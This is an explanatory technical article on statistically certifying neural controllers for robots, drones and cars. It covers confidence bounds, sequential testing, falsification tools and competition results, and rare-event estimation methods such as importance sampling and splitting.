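For the warehouse robot, 2,995 clean runs give a failure probability of at most 0.001 at 95% confidence. At this confidence, *n* clean runs give a bound close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean runs. Raising the confidence to 99% for the 0.001 bound increases the number of runs only from 2,995 to 4,603, whereas a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, unless the testers use a method such as importance sampling, which draws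 dangerous scenarios more often and corrects for doing so.

The 2,995 missions amount to about 50 hours of operation. A robot with a failure probability of 0.001 would have a breach about every 17 hours, or three on average over the 50 hours. It would have a 1 in 20 chance of completing all the missions without a breach.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. A robot whose true failure probability is 0.001 passes this test one time in 20, and a robot at 0.002 passes about one time in 400. The 95% is not the probability that a robot that passed is good, which also depends on how many bad robots manufacturers submit.

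### When some runs fail

Insisting on a clean batch is hard on good robots. One with a failure probability of 0.0001, ten times better than required, still has at least one failure in 2,995 runs about a quarter of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to batches with failures. If *k* of *n* runs fail, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have probability δ:

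Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* runs fail. Statistical software solves this directly, as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. With no failures it gives the earlier formula.

| Failures | Bound from 2,995 runs, 95% confidence | Runs needed for a bound of 0.001 |
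|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 7,752 |
| 10 | 0.0057 | about 16,960 |

A manufacturer who is confident in the robot might plan 7,752 runs and accept up to three failures. A robot with a failure probability of 0.0001 would pass that test more than 99% of the time, while one with a failure probability of 0.001 would pass only 5% of the time.

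Other formulas can be much worse than Clopper–Pearson. The textbook interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. If no run fails, both are zero, so the interval contains only zero, regardless of the number of runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, class this interval as unsound, meaning it is wrong more often than its stated confidence allows. The Okamoto bound, which many tools use, is sound but needs about 1.5 million runs without a failure to support the same upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability that Clopper–Pearson supports with 2,995.

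Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default settings of the available tools. A sound method was the default in five of the eight tools that work with a fixed number of runs, but in only two of the ten that keep sampling until the answer is precise enough. An authority should therefore ask which formula produced a bound and whether the bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the same 2,995 clean runs would give an upper bound of 0.0012.

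### Stopping early

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets testers stop simulating as soon as the evidence is strong enough, for example when a robot fails 20 of its first 100 runs. Testers choose a clearly acceptable failure probability, say 0.0001, and an unacceptable one, say 0.001. After each run, they calculate how likely the results so far would be under each value. They accept the robot once the results are 20 times as likely under 0.0001, and reject it once they are 20 times as likely under 0.001. The test then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of rejecting a robot whose failure probability is 0.0001, and at most a 1 in 20 chance of accepting one whose failure probability is 0.001.

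With these settings, the test accepts after 3,327 clean runs, and each failure adds 2,557 clean runs to that total. It rejects if two failures occur within roughly the first 1,790 runs. A controller that breaks the rule in 1% of missions would typically be rejected after about 200 runs. The drawback is that the test may give either answer when the true failure probability lies between the two values, in what is called the indifference region, as 0.0005 does. *SENTIL* (2026), a monitoring tool for a probabilistic version of STL, includes this test.

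Testers cannot safely recalculate an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound every few runs and stop when it looks good. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.001. The testers plan 2,995 runs, extend the batch to 4,742 if they see one failure, and extend it again to 6,294 if they see two. Each of these batch sizes comes from the table above and would be correct as a plan on its own. But together they give the robot three chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% at the first look to 7.6% by the second and 9.4% by the third.

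Restarting the count after each failure is even worse. A robot with a failure probability of 0.001 takes about 19,000 runs on average to reach 2,995 clean runs in a row. A thousand real-time simulators can finish that many runs in 19 minutes. With enough computing time, any robot with some chance of completing a mission safely would pass.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same mistake in the correctness proofs of published algorithms. The usual fix is to divide the 5% error probability between the planned looks at the data. Three equal shares would require 4,093 clean runs at the first look instead of 2,995. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) builds a stopping rule from Clopper–Pearson intervals with a stricter error level at every stage. A confidence sequence gives a bound after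 every run, and with 95% probability all the bounds are true at once, so testers can stop whenever they like.

### A Clopper–Pearson study of neural controllers

*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applies the Clopper–Pearson calculation to STL formulas for three simulated machines with neural controllers. In the mountain-car problem, a car must climb out of a valley within 4, 7 or 10 seconds from a random starting position and speed. A two-legged robot must walk a set distance in five seconds without falling, drifting sideways by more than 0.5 or tilting by more than 45 degrees. The third controller must levitate a magnet above an electromagnet and keep the magnet's accumulated position error below a limit for five seconds.

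The walking robot's network has two layers of 400 nodes, which made it too large for the proof tools of the time. Sampling needed an average of between about 2 and 330 runs to reach a verdict, and never took more than a minute. So few runs were enough because the thresholds all lay between 2% and 90%. For example, two failures in a row are enough to reject the claim that a car succeeds 90% of the time, because if the claim were true, they would happen only once in a hundred tries. Certifying a warehouse robot to a failure probability of one in a million would take far more than 330 runs.

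The algorithm draws a batch of runs, calculates the chance that its current answer is wrong, and repeats until that chance falls below a preset level such as 5%. Zarei and colleagues state that the final answer is then wrong at most 5% of the time, but this cannot be true when the true probability is close to the threshold. For example, if the formula must hold with a probability above 50% and the true value is 50.001%, the results of millions of runs are practically those of a fair coin. The share of runs that satisfy the formula eventually drifts far enough from half to trigger the stopping rule. It drifts in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one, so the algorithm would be wrong nearly half the time.

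Each verification was repeated 100 times to count how many repetitions agreed with the majority. At the 5% level, the lowest count was 92. Even if the true agreement rate were 95%, a count of 92 or fewer would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the experiment was too small to confirm or refute the stated error rate.

### Using the size of the scores

Three families of methods use the robustness scores instead of only counting failures, and their guarantees differ in ways that matter to an authority.

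The scenario approach grew out of work by Calafiore, Campi and Garatti in the 2000s. It covers a design that engineers have optimized so that it works in *N* randomly drawn scenarios. Let *d* be the number of quantities they tuned. If the optimization problem is convex (roughly, any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable), the chance that the chosen design fails in more than a fraction ε of all scenarios is at most

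Σ C(*N*, *i*) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1.

Suppose the engineers freeze the robot's network and tune only a speed cap, choosing the highest cap at which the robot passes all 2,995 scenarios. If lowering the cap never causes a failure, *d* is 1 and the sum is just (1 − ε)ᴺ. The failure probability is then at most 0.001 at 95% confidence, even though the same runs determined the cap. Tuning ten quantities would take about 15,700 runs for the same guarantee. The theorem does not extend to training the network, because averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one, which violates the theorem's convexity condition. Later versions drop this condition and count how many of the scenarios affected the result.

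The same theorem also bounds the margin. If the lowest of 2,995 scores is 0.02, then with 95% confidence at least 99.9% of missions would score 0.02 or more. This margin is the amount of simulator error the result could tolerate.

Conformal prediction bounds the probability that the next run scores below every recorded run. If 999 recorded runs and one new run come independently from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new run scores below all the others with probability at most 1 in 1,000. This takes a third as many runs as the bound above, but the probability is an average over possible recorded batches as well as new runs. For about 37% of batches, the chance that the next run scores lower than the whole batch exceeds 1 in 1,000, and for one batch in 20 it is about 3 in 1,000 or more. An authority approves one robot on the basis of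 one batch, so the scenario approach's guarantee is closer to what it needs.

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, map where a system is safe. They first fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the robustness score from the scenario's parameters. They use further simulations to find a distance *d* such that the true score lies within *d* of the prediction with probability at least 1 − ε. If the interval from *d* below the prediction to *d* above it is entirely above zero throughout a region of parameters, they label the region safe. If it is entirely below zero, they label the region unsafe, and if it includes zero, they split the region and try again.

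As Fan and colleagues say, the method can give the required guarantee with any number of runs, because a poor surrogate only makes the interval wider. But with 99 test runs and ε below 1%, the standard procedure has to make the interval infinitely wide. A useful guarantee with ε at one in a million would need about a million runs. The probability is also an average over the region, so if the surrogate is wrong in 1% of scenarios, those could be the ones in which a worker steps out from behind a shelf.

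### Risk measures and six racing controllers

Risk measures, which come from finance, summarize the worst part of the score distribution. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies them to the negated robustness score, which is positive when a run breaks the rule. The value-at-risk at level 0.9 is the smallest value that the negated score does not exceed in at least 90% of runs. The conditional value-at-risk at that level is the average negated score of the worst 10% of runs.

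The upper bound on value-at-risk is a slightly higher percentile of the recorded costs than the one being estimated. With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, the correction is 1.6 percentage points, so the recorded 91.6th percentile is an upper bound on the true 90th. The bound on conditional value-at-risk also requires a known worst possible cost. It is computed by moving some of the probability, about 0.55% for 50,000 runs, to that worst cost and then averaging the worst tenth. With 95% confidence, the true average of the worst tenth is no higher than this result.

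One study tested six neural controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car that has to take a right-angled turn in a corridor without touching the walls. The car senses the walls with 21 laser beams. Each controller drove 50,000 simulated runs with each of three sensor models, for a total of 900,000 runs. The first model returned the correct distances with a little noise. The second dropped five beams at random in each run to imitate reflective surfaces. The third was a neural network trained to reproduce recordings from the real sensor.

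With the nearly perfect sensor, all six controllers had negative risk values, from −0.091 to −0.037 for value-at-risk. With either of the other two sensors, all six had positive values, which, given the percentile correction, means each controller broke the rule in more than 8% of the recorded runs. The ranking also changed. The controller with the lowest value-at-risk on the nearly perfect sensor had the highest on the imitation of the real one, and the best controller on the imitation was second-worst on the nearly perfect sensor. Fifty thousand runs made the statistical error very small, but each result applied only to the sensor model that produced it.

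A second experiment shows what conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst tenth of runs, adds to value-at-risk. An underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline and return within a set time whenever it left a given range of distances from the pipe. In a detailed physics simulator, one of four controllers had a value-at-risk of −6.0, which looks comfortable, but a conditional value-at-risk of +8.8, because most of its runs were fine and the worst were very bad. These figures are better read as estimates than as 95% bounds. With only 300 runs, the published correction for value-at-risk adds 16 percentage points to the 90th percentile, which puts it above 100.

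This correction requires far too many runs when failures are rare. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with it would take about 19 million runs, whereas the scenario approach needs only 2,995 and uses their lowest score as the bound. Risk measures are more useful for comparing controllers and judging how severe their failures are than for showing that failures almost never happen.

### Independence, time and a frozen controller

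All of these bounds assume that the runs are independent, which is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a thousand simulators start with the same default random seed and each run three missions without a failure. The log then contains 3,000 clean missions, but only three are distinct, so the data support an upper bound of only 63% on the failure probability.

A subtler mistake is to simulate 50 separate hours of work, cut each into 60 missions, and count the result as 3,000 independent samples. Within an hour, the floor, the shelves and the workers stay the same, so if one mission is safe the next probably is too. The independent samples are therefore the hours. Fifty hours without a breach show that at most 5.8% of hours contain one, which is much weaker than the bound of 0.1% per mission that 3,000 independent missions would give. Drawing the conditions afresh for every mission avoids the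 problem. The draws must also match how often each condition occurs in operation, because a random sample of quiet night shifts gives no bound for busy days.

The bound applies only to missions of the length tested. An eight-hour shift contains 480 one-minute missions, and with a failure probability of 0.001 per mission, the chance of at least one breach in a shift is 38% if the missions are independent. Some faults also take hours to develop, such as a slow drift in the robot's estimate of its own position, and a simulation that resets the robot every minute will never show them.

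The controller must stay the same throughout the test, because one that keeps learning has no single failure probability to bound. Random choices by the controller are harmless if the simulator draws them afresh in each run. The tested version must also be the one that ships. Converting a network to another file format for the robot's computer can change its arithmetic slightly, so it is safest to test the converted file.

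### Training between checks

Engineers usually test a controller, retrain it on the failures they find, and test it again. If they reuse the same 2,995 scenarios after retraining, passing all of them does not bound the failure probability. The network has trained on the scenarios it failed, and it may have learned those without getting better at similar ones.

Fresh scenarios solve that problem, but engineers who test new versions until one passes will eventually certify a bad controller if they never produce a good one. Suppose each new version has a true failure probability of 0.001 and faces 2,995 fresh scenarios. Each has a 5% chance of passing all of them, so the chance that at least one version has passed is 40% after ten rounds and 64% after twenty. Since the engineers stop at the first pass and submit that version, the "95% confidence" on its certificate is wrong.

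The engineers can fix this in two ways. If they plan at most ten rounds, they can allow a 0.5% error in each, which raises the requirement to 5,296 clean runs per round. If they don't know the number of rounds in advance, they can allow an error of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)) in round *k*, and the allowances will never total more than 5%. The first round then takes 3,688 clean runs and the tenth takes 7,693. A thousand simulators would finish the tenth round in about eight minutes.

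The other fix is to treat the whole loop as development. Once it ends, the engineers freeze the controller and someone else tests it once, on scenarios that nobody has used. That final test can use the full 5%. If the robot fails and the engineers produce a new version, testing that version has to count as a second attempt. An authority can enforce this only if it knows about every attempt, including the failed ones.

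Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) built an automatic loop of this kind in *SMC-ES*. It trains a network by randomly changing the weights and moving them in the direction that scores better, then tests the network on new random scenarios and adds any failures to the training set. A controller passes if, with 99% confidence, it breaks its requirements in at most 1% of scenarios. *SMC-ES* also applies the safety part of this check to 25 published controllers for simulated walking robots, of which only six passed. Those networks had learned to earn a high average reward, which a controller can do even if it occasionally falls.

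The loop uses the same 1% error allowance in every round, and the proof of correctness covers only the final check. This probably had little effect. Bounding the failure probability at 1% with 99% confidence requires only 459 clean runs, but Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 for each pass. A controller that fails in 1% of scenarios would complete 1,000 runs without a failure about once in 23,000 attempts, so even 200 rounds would keep the total probability of error below 1%.

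### From the check to real machines

In August 2026 a second team, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, extended the loop in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). The loop begins with a small region of starting states where control theory can prove a simple linear controller safe under its modelling assumptions. It trains a network on that region and checks it against the same 1% limits. If the network passes, the loop enlarges the region in one direction and repeats. If no controller passes, it returns to the last controller that passed and tries another direction.

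The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting region for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so if these figures are volumes, both regions grew by about 57% per dimension. In the same simulators, four controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning methods all failed the check, with violation rates between 2.6% and 54%.

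Each final controller is certified with 99% confidence to break a limit or fall short of its promised performance in at most 1% of runs of the tested length, if the simulator draws the starting state uniformly from the region and adds the specified random disturbances. The check restarts with new scenarios after every retraining, and Curcio and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the last controller to pass.

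When starting states are drawn uniformly from the twelve-dimensional region, very few fall near its centre. The inner half of the region, meaning all states less than halfway from the centre to the edge, contains only 1/2¹² of its volume, or about one part in 4,100. A check with 1,000 runs would most likely include no starting state from there, even though a quadrotor in normal hover spends most of its time near the centre. The runs do pass through those states as the controller recovers, but the check could easily miss a fault that appears only when a flight starts near hover.

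The certificate does not cover the physical trials. The cart started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 m from its target, with and without a large fan blowing at it. Without the fan, the network trained with added noise settled within 1.7 seconds each time, while the linear controller took at least 19 seconds. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in a small indoor cage. With the fan on, the linear controller failed and both networks finished the course.

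These trials show that the networks can work on real hardware, but they are far too few to bound a failure probability. If the six cart conditions had been drawn at random and each counted as one success, they would support a bound of only 39%. The researchers chose the conditions themselves, so even that bound does not apply.

Curcio and colleagues also tested controllers from the first stage of training, which had passed the statistical check on a smaller region. One of the two cart controllers failed to stabilize the pole when deployed, and neither quadrotor controller completed its course in a more detailed simulator. They conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving a controller to real hardware. The quadrotor failures also show that a controller can meet its statistical bound in one simulator and crash in another.

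## Searching for failures and estimating rare ones

Random runs are a slow way to find failures in a good controller. If the warehouse robot breaks its rule in one mission in a million, a thousand simulators running in real time will produce about one breach every 17 hours, and most of the other missions will take place in quiet aisles. Testers can find examples of failure faster by searching for scenarios in which the robot fails, which is called falsification. To estimate the failure probability with fewer runs, they can instead draw dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and correct the failure count afterwards.

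### Minimizing the score

Falsification looks for a run with a negative robustness score, meaning one that breaks the formula. The engineers describe a scenario as a list of numbers, such as a worker's starting position and walking speed and the grip of the floor, and set a permitted range for each. A search program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a scenario within the ranges.
2. Simulate it and score the run.
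3. Stop if the score is negative, because the scenario is a counterexample to the claim that the robot always obeys the rule.
4. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose a scenario that is likely to score lower.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, so a scenario is a list of ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a score of about 0.4. Full throttle at all seven moments is a counterexample, with a top speed of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2. In ten trials of up to 1,500 runs each, choosing all ten numbers at random never produced a counterexample.

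### Search methods and tools

A small change in a scenario can change the score abruptly, for example when it makes the robot pass a worker on the left instead of the right. A search that only moves to lower scores can therefore get stuck in a region where every run satisfies the rule.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model predicts a score for each untested scenario, with an uncertainty. The method then runs the scenario with the greatest expected improvement on the lowest score so far, which may have a low predicted score or a very uncertain one. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) recommend Bayesian optimization when simulations take a lot of computing time, because refitting the model takes computing time too.

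Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, discards those with high scores and varies the rest. It needs little calculation between runs but usually more runs. Reinforcement learning makes choices at each moment during the run, such as whether the worker turns or speeds up, and learns from rewards which choices lead to a breach.

S-TaLiRo and Breach are MATLAB toolboxes that score runs against temporal-logic formulas and search for low scores. PSY-TaLiRo is a Python version of S-TaLiRo. In 2019, researchers at Berkeley released VerifAI, a toolkit designed for systems with learned components. Its users can describe scenes and their probabilities in the Scenic language.

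The newest searches use language models. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the model the formula, the names of the inputs, the latest results and the moment that determined each score, and the model proposes the next scenario. On 14 of 21 benchmark rules, this method did at least as well as the best tool in the 2025 competition, and for six rules the first simulation broke the rule in all ten trials. The model can use general knowledge, such as what a throttle does, to propose inputs that might make a car go too fast. Such knowledge helped much less with a neural network that levitates a magnet. For that network, the language model found a violation in one of ten trials, with up to 100 simulations per trial, while random testing found one in every trial, after 39 simulations on average.

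### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes a falsification category. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had eight tools. Each tool had ten trials per rule and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. For four rules with a fixed input format, the table shows how many trials produced a counterexample and the average number of simulations in those trials.

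| Rule | Random testing | PSY-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimization) | ForeSee (tree search with an evolutionary method) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10; 1,132 | 8 of 10; 473 | 10 of 10; 31 | 10 of 10; 1 |
| After shifting into first gear, the car stays there for 2.5 s | 10 of 10; 21 | 10 of 10; 10 | 10 of 10; 34 | 10 of 10; 41 | 10 of 10; 36 |
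| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 of 10; 472 | 6 of 10; 782 | 10 of 10; 252 | 10 of 10; 53 | 9 of 10; 317 |
| The last two of five cars in a line stay within 40 of each other | 10 of 10; 16 | 10 of 10; 18 | 10 of 10; 39 | 10 of 10; 5 | 10 of 10; 2 |

Khandait and colleagues name no winner because no tool was clearly better than all the others. Random testing beat several of the tools on the gear rule. PSY-TaLiRo shared its 1,500 simulations among all the rules for a model, so its 2025 figures understate what it can do on a single rule. ForeSee handles mixed units by scoring only some parts of a formula numerically and treating the rest as true or false.

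Run counts can also leave out preparation. In the 2019 competition, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a tool called falsify needed just one simulation on some problems, but only after training. In the 2026 competition, ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote search hints by hand, such as keeping the throttle high.

The organizers replay the submitted counterexamples with an independent checker. It once rejected valid inputs because the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees and the exported file rounded values just under the limit up to 61.2. An authority that asks for counterexamples should therefore require the exact inputs, any random seeds, and the simulator version.

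### Finding the likely failures of ACAS X

The scenario with the lowest score may be one that will never occur, such as a worker sprinting at the robot and diving under it. *Testing "it" in an open world assumption* (Fainekos, 2023) reports 1,000 driving tests in which 60% of runs broke a collision-avoidance rule but only 23% broke responsibility-sensitive safety, which accounts for the other vehicles' actions. A search that uses a rule forbidding only collisions will find many crashes that no driver could have avoided.

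Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead looked for the most probable path to a failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X designed to replace TCAS, the existing collision-warning system on airliners. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model based on radar data supplied the starting positions and the probabilities of different manoeuvres. They then searched over the ways the pilots could fly when not following an advisory.

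The search program received the logarithm of each choice's probability as a reward, so unlikely manoeuvres lowered the total. At the end, it received a bonus if there was a near-collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise, it received a penalty equal to their closest distance. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the path with the highest total is the most probable one that ends in a near-collision, provided the bonus is large enough.

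The prototype was a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the search could not save a situation and return to it. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, because replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter.

The search found a near-collision from 18 of 100 two-aircraft starting situations and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. Random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so one began its climb from below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same vertical instruction, so they came closer without separating in height. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on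 it.

A second version of the method looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. After updating a controller, a manufacturer could use the same method to look for scenarios that the old version handled but the new one does not.

The search steered the pilots towards near-collisions, so the 18% is not a failure probability. A later prototype had a near-collision in 0.017% of nearly six million random encounters from the same statistical model.

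### When a search finds nothing

The search found no near-collision from the other 82 starting situations. As Lee and colleagues say, either none was possible or the search missed it. One of the competition's rules concerns a steam condenser that a neural network controls. None of the 2026 entrants that reported results for this rule found a violation, but FReaK, a tool that did not take part that year, had broken it in all ten of its 2025 trials after 45 simulations on average. (Entrants could choose how to build their input signals for this test, so FReaK may have tried signals that the others could not produce.)

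A search that finds no failures does not bound the failure probability. The zero-failure bound requires independent random draws from the scenario distribution, but a search picks each scenario based on earlier scores. It might spend 2,900 of 2,995 runs around one blind corner, and those runs could all pass even if the robot fails elsewhere.

Random testing of the condenser also found no violations in ten trials of up to 1,500 runs each. If those 15,000 runs were independent, they support an upper bound of 0.02% on the share of randomly drawn inputs that break the rule. FReaK's counterexamples are consistent with this bound because they show only that such inputs exist.

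The simplest way to both search for failures and bound their probability is to set aside some runs for random sampling. A manufacturer could use 20,000 runs for the search, then run 2,995 scenarios drawn independently from the scenario distribution and calculate the bound from those runs alone.

A search can also give a guarantee if the engineers know how fast the score can change. Suppose each scenario parameter runs from 0 to 1, and moving every parameter by at most 0.12 changes the score by at most 0.12. A run that scores at least 0.12 rules out a breach in any scenario within 0.12 of it on every parameter. A grid of 25 such runs covers every scenario when there are two parameters, but ten parameters require 5¹⁰ runs, or nearly 10 million. The engineers must also justify the limit on the rate of change, which is difficult for a learned controller that may suddenly switch from braking to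 swerving.

Part-X replaces this strict limit with a statistical model. Like the method of Fan and colleagues, it labels regions of the scenario space safe or unsafe and splits the undecided ones, but it fits a separate Gaussian process to the scores in each region. It stops when it runs out of simulations or the regions become too small to split. It then estimates the share of the space in which the rule fails. That share equals the failure probability only if all scenarios in the space are equally likely, and the estimate's reliability depends on how accurately the Gaussian processes model the scores.

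The 2026 results suggest that those models can be badly wrong. One rule requires a car to stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the fixed input format, Part-X found a violation of this rule in all ten trials, yet its 95% confidence upper bound on the share of inputs that break the rule was zero. Random testing took 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that the true share is a little over 1%. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analyzing them in depth. When random sampling finds no failures, its upper bound on the failure probability is still always above zero. Fainekos nevertheless lists it as an advantage of Part-X that random sampling returns a probability of zero in this case.

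Software testers face the same question when a long test campaign finds no bugs. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and estimates how likely the next test is to reveal a new one. If three kinds of encounter each appeared exactly once in 10,000 random missions, the chance that the next mission includes a new kind is about 3 in 10,000. This estimate also assumes that the next test is drawn the same way as the previous ones.

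### Importance sampling

Importance sampling weights each failure to correct for how much more often the test draws that scenario than the scenario distribution does. If scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in the scenario distribution and *q*(*x*) in the test, a failure in *x* has weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) states that this estimate is right on average if the test distribution covers the same scenarios as the scenario distribution.

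Suppose a person steps out from behind shelving in 1% of simulated missions, and the robot breaks its rule in 5% of those missions and never in the others. Its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so 2,000 ordinary runs contain one failure on average. If the testers make a person step out in half the runs, 2,000 runs contain about 50 failures. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the extra step-outs gives the same probability, 50 × 0.02/2,000 = 0.0005.

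The estimate is also much more precise. Without reweighting, the variance per run is 0.0005 × 0.9995, or about 0.0005. With reweighting, 2.5% of runs contribute 0.02 and the rest contribute zero, so the variance is

0.025 × 0.02² − 0.0005² = 0.00000975,

which is about 51 times smaller. A standard error of 10% of the failure probability takes about 200,000 ordinary runs but only 3,900 reweighted ones.

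Making a person step out in every run would cut the variance about 105-fold, but the test would omit missions in which nobody steps out. If the robot also failed in some of those missions, the estimate would be too low no matter how many runs the testers added.

### How a failure can stay hidden

The half-and-half test can also miss a failure. Suppose glare from a loading door makes the robot fail in one in a thousand of the missions where nobody steps out. The true failure probability is then about 0.0015. In 2,000 reweighted runs, about half are ordinary missions, and the chance that none of these fails is 37%. The testers would then typically report 0.0005, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.00036 to 0.00064. The true value is more than twice the top of that interval, but the testers could not tell this from the results. A single glare failure in the runs would count as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 failures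 and triple the estimate.

It is safer to bound the failure rates of the two kinds of mission separately, allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of error. To show that the total failure probability is below 0.001, the testers could run 4,000 missions in which a person steps out and accept up to about 210 failures, which bounds the failure rate in those missions at 6%. They would also need about 9,130 ordinary missions without a failure. Plain random sampling would need about 16,960 runs, with up to ten failures, to support the same claim. A robot that fails only when someone steps out would pass either test about three times in four. The 51-fold gain in precision therefore reduces the runs needed for the certificate by only about a quarter, because most of them are ordinary missions used to rule out unexpected failures.

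Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that more runs may not, in practice, reveal a missed danger zone. Their example is a normally distributed quantity with two separate danger zones. Suppose this quantity is a robot's sideways position error in standard units, and the robot fails if the error is above 3 or below −2.4. The true failure probability is 0.0095. If the testers know only about the first zone and centre their sampling on 3, they need about 30 million runs to see one failure in the other. With 10,000 runs they would report a failure probability of about 0.00135 with a standard error of only 2%, although the true value is about seven times as high. Automatic methods that learn where to sample can make the same mistake if their early runs find only one zone.

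Arief and colleagues propose training a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, then sampling near the most likely failure in each part of the enclosed region. The resulting estimate of the failure probability is deliberately high. The guarantee that no failure lies outside the boundary assumes that a dangerous scenario stays dangerous when any of its quantities increases. This may not hold in a warehouse, where a faster worker may leave the aisle before the robot arrives.

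*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that sampling need not cover a danger zone that is much less likely than the others, because that zone adds too little to the total failure probability to change the estimate much. Testers can rely on this only if they have reason to believe the missing zone is unlikely.

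### Splitting

Splitting reaches rare failures in stages. The testers simulate 1,000 random missions and keep those whose score falls below a first threshold. They restart copies of these missions from the moment each crossed the threshold, with new random events, until they again have 1,000 runs. They repeat this with lower thresholds, down to zero. If a tenth of the runs cross the threshold at each of five stages, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In the ideal case, these 5,000 runs give a standard error of about 21% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision.

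The method works well only if a falling score is an early sign of failure. When someone is about to step out from behind shelving, a score based on the distance to the nearest visible person may stay high until the last moment. The first threshold then removes most of the missions that were about to fail, and the estimate will probably be too low. Copies that share an early history can also remain too similar. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can therefore underestimate the failure probability without visible signs, just as importance sampling can.

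### Measured speed-ups and physical tests

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) combines importance sampling with a neural network to test automated driving. When failures are rare, the method needs hundreds of times fewer runs than plain sampling. When they are more common, it needs about half as many runs as plain sampling. Training the network also takes computing time, so the method may not be worth using on a controller that fails often.

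Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments and reweighted the results, which made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it.

Few studies recreate the failures physically. The competition's checker replays counterexamples only in simulation, and Lee and colleagues report only simulated encounters. In 2020 a team that included VerifAI's developers used the tool to find scenarios for an automated car, then staged some of them on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. More than half of the staged scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, but several were not. The team staged a small number of scenarios and chose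 them deliberately, so the result does not show how often simulated failures recur on real machines in general.

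## Whether the simulated scenarios cover real operation

A bound from random runs holds for the scenarios the random number generator draws, and a search finds failures only within the ranges engineers give it. The real warehouse may contain situations nobody put into the simulator, or the same situations in different proportions.

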